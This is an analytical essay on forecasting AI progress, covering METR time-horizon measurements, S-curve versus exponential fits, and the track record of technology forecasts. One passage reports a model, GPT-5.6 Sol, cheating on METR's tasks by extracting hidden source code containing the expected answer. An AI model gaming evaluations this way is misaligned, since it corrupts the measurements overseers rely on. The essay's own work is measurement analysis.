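A long task involves many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin it. If a system gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, it completes n steps without error with probability qⁿ. This probability is one half when n = ln 0.5/ln q, so a system has even odds of completing about 69 steps without error at 99% success per step, and about 693 steps at 99.9%.

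Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes its horizon, the number of steps it can be expected to complete without an error, about ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha and colleagues use this arithmetic to argue that progress which looks negligible on short questions can be large on long tasks. When error rates are small, halving them roughly doubles the horizon, so the horizon grows exponentially as long as developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals. People who look only at per-step scores may therefore see stagnation during a period when horizons are growing rapidly.

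Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), applied a half-life model to METR's data. The model assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a human would take to do it. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of a certain length, called its 50% horizon, it succeeds 25% of the time on tasks twice as long and 12.5% of the time on tasks three times as long. Under this model, the horizon for 80% success is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the horizon for 99% success is about a seventieth of it.

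The predicted 80% horizon is somewhat too long. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, while a half-life would make them about three times shorter. Real errors are also not independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which one mistake made later ones more likely, although a model trained to reason before answering stayed relatively accurate even after 100 turns. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which the simple formula doesn't account for. The arithmetic shows how modest gains could produce long horizons, but it doesn't prove that they came about this way.

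### Objections to the time horizon

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so contrived that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A program scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, few resources are scarce, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR itself listed these differences from real work and tried to find out how much they matter. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones, but it improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks.

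METR also tested AI systems on a few real jobs from its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. An hour on METR's scale can therefore correspond to between 3 and 12 minutes for someone who knows the project. Differences between fields are greater. A note for METR by one of the study's main authors gives time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

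METR generally replies that the growth rate of time horizons matters more than their current length. If horizons on real work were ten times shorter but doubled at the same rate, they would lag by 3.3 doublings, or about 21 months at the pace since 2019 and 10 months at the pace since 2024. This reply fails if horizons on real work also grow more slowly, as Ramez Naam claims in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data OpenAI released about its own research work, he finds that the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Four months at one company is a short record for estimating a long-run rate, but evidence of this kind could show that METR's trend holds only for tidy tasks.

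The estimates of how long tasks take humans are another weakness. Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks listed as longest tend to be ones whose length was overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by around 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

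A 30% error is only about half a doubling, and the series runs from seconds to hours, so random errors change the long-run doubling time very little. Tom Cunningham at METR has pointed out that an error affecting mainly long tasks could still distort the recent trend. This is hard to rule out because only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times.

Many users would also want better than even odds of success. The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207. The gap is wider than usual for Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

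Part of that gap comes from the logistic curve. Because the curve has a single slope, a few failures on very easy tasks make the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR recalculated the horizons for Opus 4.6 after counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, which can only improve the model's record. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled. Because the 50% horizon can fall when performance improves, it is a poor guide to differences between individual models, even if it is adequate for a trend over several years.

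### The ceiling

METR's task suite is also running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the system fails. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR called the enlarged suite nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report*, weeks after introducing it, and now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

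With so few long tasks, a handful of results can move the estimate by hours. Excluding public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on five public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Timothy B. Lee later concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

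Cheating also made it hard to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. The highest figure is over four and a half doublings above the lowest, which is more than a year of progress even if the horizon doubles every 89 days. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

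In September 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks related to AI research, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

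## Whether the data can tell an exponential from an S-curve

Nobody expects time horizons to double forever. The useful question is whether the measurements so far give any sign of when the growth will level off. They give very little, and the reason lies in the equation of the S-curve:

S(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the date of the inflection point and α is the initial growth rate. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as M · e^(α(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. The logistic curve divided by this exponential is exactly 1 − S/M, so a curve that has reached 1% of its ceiling is 1% below the exponential, and one that has reached 10% is 10% below. Even at the inflection point, it is only one doubling behind. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from two to eight hours, so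 the error on a single model can be as large as that gap.

Early data also can't separate the height of the ceiling from the date of the inflection point. Suppose two logistic curves start at about 1 and double at the same initial rate, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After the time an exponential needs for four doublings, they reach 13.8 and 15.7, a difference of 14%. For a quantity that doubles every 207 days, METR's original estimate, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 23 months.

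### Finding a ceiling from early data

*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) reports a study with Alain Debecker that fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data to measure how much of an S-curve forecasters need to see. If the data cover at least half of the curve, up to the inflection point, and each measurement is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is off by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. This result doesn't support estimates of the ceiling made before growth has begun to slow, and METR's time horizons are far less accurate than the 10% it requires.

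Fitted S-curves also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis had fitted at least 15,000 logistic curves to real data by the time he wrote *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007). He warned that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data permit, and that noisier data make this worse. His remedy was to fit the same data several times with different weights and keep the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Modis also wanted a reason to expect an S-curve, such as a population multiplying in a niche of limited size. Task length has no obvious equivalent of that limit.

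Epidemics eventually slow because they run out of people to infect, but their turning points are still hard to predict. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) fitted a model of infection and lockdown to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well, but its 95% range for the future included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the existing lockdown would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, after the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

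Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise with error-free simulated cases, and the possible futures still spread widely, so better data would not have solved the problem. A bend in the curve can also mislead. In their model, a lockdown that is too weak bends the curve for a while, and then cases grow exponentially again at a lower rate. A slowdown in AI progress could likewise lead to slower exponential growth rather than a ceiling.

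Two other outbreaks show how late the data become informative. For Zika in Brazil, *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports that estimates of the final number of cases stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point. Knowing how Zika spreads helped, because mosquitoes become scarce from May, so the turning point probably had to come before then. For SARS in Toronto, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that its method could detect turning points only five to ten days after they had happened. One of these turning points was the start of a second wave, after the first had completed its S-curve.

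### Logistic curves for METR's chart

Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted their data much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. METR didn't prefer a logistic curve because it had seen no evidence of a slowdown, and because with only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data could produce "wildly different asymptotes". Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the straight line on METR's chart is an observed pattern, not an assumption built into the measurements.

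In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's own data to reach a different conclusion. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons, in minutes, of the 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, which would mean that growth had already stopped getting steeper.

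Their second model describes AI progress as two technologies. One is the base model, which improves with more data and larger size. The other is reasoning, the training of models to work through a problem step by step, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model multiplies them:

horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here b and r are logistic functions of the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights, and r applies only to models with reasoning. The best fit put the inflection points at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. In this fit, reasoning became the main source of growth just as growth in base capability was slowing, and the combined curve looked exponential.

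Ge and colleagues compared the curves by mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and measured horizons. The last column shows the square root of this error, which is the size of a typical miss.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One logistic curve | Horizons in minutes | 27.4 | 5 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.9 | 18 |
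| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Success or failure on each task | 203.7 | 14 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success or failure on each task | 2,874.7 | 54 |

The error measure favours the single logistic curve, which seems to fit much better than the alternatives. Squaring errors in minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% miss on a 5-minute horizon is half a minute, or 0.25 when squared. A 10% miss on GPT-5's horizon, then estimated at 137 minutes, is 13.7 minutes, or 188 when squared, so it counts 750 times as much. With 15 models, a single miss of 71 minutes would account for METR's entire error.

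METR fitted the logarithms of its horizons, so a 10% miss counts about the same at any length. That suits data whose errors are roughly proportional to their size, as METR's are. Castro and colleagues also fitted their infection counts on a logarithmic scale, because a linear scale would have given too much weight to later dates. The comparison therefore judged both curves by the error that the logistic had been fitted to minimise, although the exponential had been fitted to minimise a different one.

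In the last row of the table, the model with two exponentials has an error more than eight times as large as that of METR's curve. The model can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the weight on reasoning is close to zero, so it should fit at least as well. The larger error must therefore come from the fitting method and not from the shape of the curve. Ge and colleagues themselves say that the comparison is unfair because the methods differ. They also say that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part models have more adjustable parameters than METR's.

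### Testing the predicted ceiling

New data allow a fairer test of the single logistic curve. Its ceiling is twice its horizon at the inflection point, which fell on 6 June 2025. Two leading models came out on either side of that date, o3 in April and Grok 4 in July. Their horizons on METR's original task suite were 1 hour 32 minutes and 1 hour 50 minutes, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The curve's typical error was only five minutes, so it must have passed close to both. Its ceiling was therefore between about 3 and 3.7 hours.

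Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, has a measured horizon of about 12 hours, more than three times that ceiling. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than four times the ceiling.

Part of the gap comes from the January 2026 change of task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it between 4.8 and 5.7 hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is still more than twice the adjusted ceiling, although its wide confidence interval extends down to about that level. Mythos Preview's horizon is almost three times the adjusted ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its tracker in December 2025 but is not among the 15 models, was already level with the adjusted ceiling at 5 hours 20 minutes.

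Correcting errors in the human times is unlikely to make the S-curve fit the later measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But such an error would shift the S-curve's ceiling and the later measurements together. In the same analysis, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The only bias ErnestScribbler could not test for was that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time as well.

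The 2026 measurements refute the ceiling of three or four hours, and with it the claim that the inflection point had passed by June 2025. Modis warned about this mistake of setting a ceiling too low from noisy early data. The conference version of the paper nevertheless has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and its abstract repeats that the inflection point "has already passed".

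The data still allow a logistic curve with a higher ceiling. Anyone could refit the curve to include Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and get a later inflection point, and METR's suite has too few long tasks to show whether growth is slowing once time horizons pass 16 hours. Ge and colleagues' more modest claim that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile also still stands. They called continued exponential improvement plausible, and their own curve failed within weeks, which is further evidence that fits to this series are fragile.

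### Stacked S-curves and breakthroughs

The two-part model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If METR's line passed near o3 and Grok 4 in June 2025 and kept doubling about every seven months, both models project about six or seven hours for July 2026, or nine to eleven after allowing for the new task suite. Mythos Preview had already exceeded these figures in March. Both the two-part model and METR's original exponential were therefore too low, so this result can't be used to choose between them.

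The plateau was due only after that date. In November 2026 METR published an updated chart with much longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful. The continued gains are evidence against an early plateau on tasks that a program can score. The weak results on judgement show that ability there is low, but it could be growing quickly, slowly or not at all.

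The idea of multiplied S-curves is more likely to hold up than the dates Ge and colleagues attached to it. When quantities are multiplied, their percentage growth rates add, at least over short periods. If two technologies each contribute 50 percentage points to annual growth, overall growth is 100% a year. When one levels off, growth falls to 50%, and when both have levelled off, it stops. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points.

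That proof implies that when a fixed set of logistic curves is multiplied in this way, the product's percentage growth rate can only fall, because each factor's growth rate falls from the start. But METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024. The model can match that only if a new factor starts partway through, as reasoning does in the fitted model, where it contributes nothing before o1-preview.

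The paper's most important claim is therefore that exponential growth needs new breakthroughs to sustain it. On this view, METR's straight line is a forecast that researchers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning, at about the same rate as before. Kurzweil's chain of technologies also depends on new breakthroughs, but he expects the next one to be ready in time. A time series can show only that successors arrived in the past. Ge and colleagues leave the question of whether another is coming to people who know the technology.

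One reason to expect a slowdown is that developers can rapidly multiply the computing power they spend on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, only while it is a small share of the total. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* estimates that the time horizon is growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. This would end the burst of growth from reasoning without implying a ceiling. On METR's chart, it would look like the bend in Castro's epidemic model, from one exponential to a slower one.

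### Four futures from the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests the shape of the trend with one statistical model that covers both tasks and AI systems. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, the model uses item response theory, but it assumes that a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, and that tasks of the same length may differ in difficulty. The paper fits four possible paths for ability over time and checks how well each predicts results left out of the fit.

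The four paths did almost equally well, but their forecasts differed, as the average estimates for two milestones show (95% ranges in brackets).

| Path of ability | Growth of the time horizon | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–October 2033) |
| Power law | Somewhat faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027–January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028–January 2033) |
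| Quadratic | Superexponential | November 2027 (March 2027–October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028–March 2032) |
| S-curve | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

A fifth version, in which ability reaches infinity at a finite date, was even less informative. The estimated date hardly moved from the analyst's starting assumption, so the data contributed almost nothing to it.

These ranges are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exact. It also relies mainly on newer models. A commenter with access to METR's older results expected the full record since 2019 to favour an exponential or something slightly faster. When the analyst added the older models, the four paths still fitted about equally well, although none fitted the change of pace around 2024 well. The power law allowed for growth either faster or slower than exponential, and its fit did not support slower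 growth. The data therefore contain some evidence against a gradual slowdown up to that point, but almost none about a later ceiling.

The S-curve in this analysis also differs from the one Ge and colleagues fitted because it applies to ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the time horizon, while theirs applies to the horizon in minutes. As a result, being past the inflection point can mean that progress is nearly over or that most of it is still to come. Suppose that horizons start at one minute and will level off at 100 hours. If the logarithm follows the S-curve, the inflection point comes at 77 minutes, and the horizon still has a 77-fold increase ahead of it. If the minutes follow the S-curve, the inflection point comes at 50 hours, with only one doubling left.

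### When an exponential has to end

Every exponential eventually ends, but Scott Alexander argues in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that we can't tell from this when growth will stop. He is responding to some people's conclusion that AI progress will level off before it reaches any alarming height. His examples include United Nations projections that repeatedly and wrongly showed falling birth rates flattening, and forecasts that repeatedly and wrongly showed the growth of solar power stopping. Among these examples, he gives first place to the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, because the next AI model landed far above it.

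Alexander prefers to predict when a trend will end by looking at its causes. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next. With AI, forecasters understand some of the causes, such as the cost of data centres, but know much less about how long researchers will keep finding new methods.

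He proposes Lindy's law for a trend whose causes are completely unknown. Under this rule, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. If AI's rapid growth began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, so the median estimate is that it will last another seven years. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%.

This estimate depends on when the trend is taken to have started. Alexander applies the rule to the time since a trend last changed shape, and METR's doubling time shortened around 2024. Measured from then, the current trend is about two years old in 2026, and the same formula gives a 50% chance of another change within two years. That change could also be a further acceleration, since the rule doesn't predict direction. Alexander places the burden of proof on those who say that AI will never reach some frightening level, but given the statistical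 evidence, anyone who gives a date by which it will has a similar burden.

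## How past forecasts of technology have turned out

The record of earlier forecasts can show how far extrapolations usually miss, even if the data can't show whether a trend will continue. The best test is a hindcast, in which researchers fit a forecasting method only to data from before a chosen past date and compare its predictions with what happened next. Few studies meet this standard. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, started from the full text of 327 articles and kept 25. The rest did not describe their methods or data clearly enough, or did not test their forecasts on data held back from the fit.

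### Progress with time and progress with production

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six proposed laws of progress across 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium, solar panels and beer. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of unbroken yearly figures for cost and production. The generalised form of Moore's law holds that a product's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft, holds that cost falls by the same percentage every time cumulative production (all the units ever made) doubles. The other four laws used annual production, a one-year delay, or a combination of factors.

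Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The choice of law mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Nordhaus's law, which combines time with cumulative production, performed worst. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts of later costs had such large and erratic errors that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. METR's trend line also fits its data closely. Ge and colleagues note that its R² is 0.98, which means it accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the time horizons. Nordhaus's law fitted well and still forecast badly, which is a reason not to treat the R² as a measure of how well METR's line will predict.

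Moore's and Wright's laws were almost equally accurate because production also tends to grow exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cost of solar panels fell at a logarithmic rate of 12.1% a year while cumulative production grew at 31.8%. At those rates, cumulative production doubles every 2.2 years. Moore's law, with cost falling by 11% a year, and Wright's law, with cost falling by 23% per doubling of cumulative production, then describe the same history equally well.

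Moore's law and Wright's law would disagree if production growth changed. If it slowed, Moore's law would still predict the usual yearly fall in cost, while Wright's law would predict a smaller one. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to find out which law is right. Lafond and colleagues cite one study that supports Moore's law. In the fields it examined, costs kept falling exponentially although the number of patents, a stand-in for experience, did not grow exponentially. Even so, the good record of forecasts based on time alone comes mostly from technologies whose inputs were also growing exponentially, so it is weak evidence about what would happen to AI if people stopped adding to its inputs.

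### How quickly forecasts go wrong

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error to expect when forecasting a technology's cost. They treat the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the price of solar panels one year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price. A forecast from a trend line fitted by ordinary regression would instead have the price return to the line.

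To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from the latest value. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error τ years ahead is

K√(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term under the root, τ, comes from new shocks that will pile up after the forecast. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift, because a mistake in the yearly rate repeats itself every year. More past data shrinks the second term but does nothing about the first.

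With ten years of data, the typical error five years ahead is K√(5 + 2.5), or 2.7K. Ten years ahead it is K√(10 + 10), or 4.5K, and half of the sum under the root comes from misjudging the drift. These errors are in natural logarithms, so an error of 0.69 means the forecast is off by a factor of two. The table applies the formula to some of Farmer and Lafond's technologies, again with ten years of data.

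| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | K | Typical miss after 5 years | Typical miss after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVC plastic | 7% | 0.06 | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 0.38 | 2.8-fold | 5.5-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 10-fold | 41-fold |

Transistor costs fall 39% a year, or about 150-fold in ten years, so a threefold forecast error is small compared with the progress itself. A twofold error is serious for solar modules, because their cost is expected to fall only 2.7-fold in that time. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that K, their measure of volatility, rises roughly in proportion to the rate of improvement, but they could only guess at the reason.

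They tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts, each based on five yearly changes and reaching up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula ignores the tendency of good and bad years to come in runs. Allowing for this makes the typical error it predicts about 1.4 times as large in logarithms, which raises the ten-year miss for transistors from 2.9-fold to about 4.5-fold. With that correction, one formula described the errors for products as different as milk and hard disks.

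### The technologies that are missing

These results describe technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear fall. The 13 included crude oil, sugar, corn and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity had risen by about 14% a year. A forecaster in 1960 could not have known that nuclear power would be among them. Experts expected it to get cheap, and Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

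Other failures were never included in the database. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, so they couldn't include a product that its makers abandoned after five years. Many of the series come from published studies of falling costs, and researchers are more likely to write such studies about successes. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is not a representative sample.

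So the formula gives the likely error for a technology that has stayed in production and kept improving, and probably understates the risk that a promising trend stops. Farmer and Lafond partly answer this by noting that some of their series contain abrupt changes of trend, which count towards the measured errors. They also found much the same pattern after removing half of the technologies at random, but removing some of the survivors can't show how the missing failures would have changed the results. The same selection applies to AI, because people choose to forecast it this way after seeing it improve quickly.

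### A hindcast of METR's trend

In March 2025, METR published its original estimate that the time horizon of AI models doubles every 207 days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 was released 346 days later, on 5 February 2026. At the estimated rate, the time horizon would have doubled 1.67 times by then, to about 190 minutes. METR measured about 12 hours, nearly four times as long and a level the trend would not have reached until March 2027.

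Progress was faster than the exponential forecast predicted. Even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is well above the prediction. But the starting point is also uncertain. If the true horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at the top of its interval, 1 hour 46 minutes, the trend leads to 5.6 hours, which is just inside the range for Opus 4.6. The forecast would therefore be right only if the measurements were much too low for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much too high for Opus 4.6.

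This miss was not unusually large by the standards of other technologies. A quantity that doubles every 207 days grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.22 a year. For a technology improving that fast, Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and noise would give a noise level, K, of about 0.95. With six years of data, the typical forecast would then be off by a factor of almost three after one year. Farmer and Lafond derived the relation from the costs of technologies that improved much more slowly, so it is only a rough guide here. But it suggests that anyone who extends a trend this steep should expect to be several times too high or too low within a year or two.

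Newer fits give faster rates. METR's figure for models since 2024 is 89 days, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) gives 129 days for the period since 2023. These rates match the recent models because they were calculated from them, so the match doesn't count as a successful forecast. The rates are forecasts only for models released later.

So far that test has been largely inconclusive. METR published its estimate of an 89-day doubling time one week before Opus 4.6 came out. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025. Growth from that point gives a horizon of 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6 with the 89-day doubling time and 6.8 hours with the old 207-day one. Both fall within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6's measured horizon, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

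According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that rate implies a horizon of 5 to 14 hours by February 2026. The measured horizon was 12 hours, so METR deserves some credit. But the remark rested on six data points and was not METR's main estimate, and a forecaster who offers both a slow rate and a fast one has a good chance of being right about one of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that extending a trend can't predict a breakthrough, and reasoning models had appeared only six months before METR published its trend.

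### Experts against simple models

People's record of forecasting technology is not reassuring, even though they can account for things that a trend line ignores, such as a new training method or a shortage of chips. In *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report that reviews of past expert forecasts find many of them inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, with the real value too often falling outside the range the expert gave. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reached a similar conclusion about the breakthrough technologies picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*.

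Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert forecasts with those from Moore's and Wright's laws. They took forecasts for six energy technologies as they would have stood in various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019. The laws did better than the experts, with ranges that more often contained the actual cost and central estimates that came closer to it. Both the experts and the laws underestimated progress on almost all the technologies. Farmer and Lafond had found a slight tendency to overestimate progress at horizons beyond 11 years, so forecasters have no standard correction to apply.

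Forecasting AI seems to be at least as hard. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a member of METR's staff describes a forecast made on 14 January 2026. The old trend pointed to a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for a possible speed-up, the forecaster chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Three weeks later Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and the forecaster raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

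A fourfold revision within weeks is large for someone who knows the data this well, especially as the same post includes a warning not to take the 12 hours literally. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, which supports the upward revision more firmly than the headline number does. People may also find it difficult to agree later on who was right. METR (2026) warned that its tasks come from a loosely defined range, and that different reasonable ways of extending this range to longer tasks could produce quite different trends.

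### Who does the grading

Kurzweil's predictions are the most famous in this field, and their accuracy rating depends on who grades them. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009. He counted 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, a success rate of 86%. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong later had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009, and they judged only about half to be right. In a second exercise, volunteers rated more than half of the predictions for 2019 as false. Many of the predictions describe how people will live and work, so the graders had to decide how common something must be to count as having happened.

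Kurzweil's numerical forecasts are easier to judge. His 2001 forecast of price-performance in 2023 was about 100 times too high. DRAM is the noisiest computer hardware in Farmer and Lafond's data, and a DRAM forecast based on 30 years of data would typically be off by a factor of about 25 after 22 years, allowing for runs of good and bad years. Kurzweil's miss was larger, though not absurdly so. He also assumed that the doubling time would shrink, which made any error in the growth rate matter more as time went on.

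The AI Futures Project has graded its own more recent forecast, *AI 2027*. The scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then AI research during 2027, and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. If that pace continued, the events the scenario places in 2027 would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project estimates mid-2028 to mid-2030.

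The 65% combines very different results. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Progress on the 80% time horizon was either 104% or 66% of the forecast pace, depending on whether the forecast is taken from a central run of the authors' model or from the curve they actually published, which contained an error.

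The averaging method also matters. The authors averaged by category, but weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which they consider less informative. This argument is reasonable, and it counts against their own forecast. Still, the grade for the same 15 predictions ranges from 65% to 84% depending on the method.

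They also lowered their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most for growth without people. They now estimate that the speed-up at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally thought it was before the scenario began.

### Forecasts that look too cautious

Other graded forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of forecasting other questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute also found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters by more than the experts.

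Part of this pattern can arise even if the forecasters are good. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) describes the problem and finds it in data from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Suppose someone gives each of ten AI milestones an even chance of happening by 2030 and is perfectly calibrated, so that five happen by then and five later. A critic who checks in 2027 can grade only the milestones that have already happened. All of them came before the forecaster's median date of 2030, so the forecaster looks too cautious, because the five later milestones can't be counted yet.

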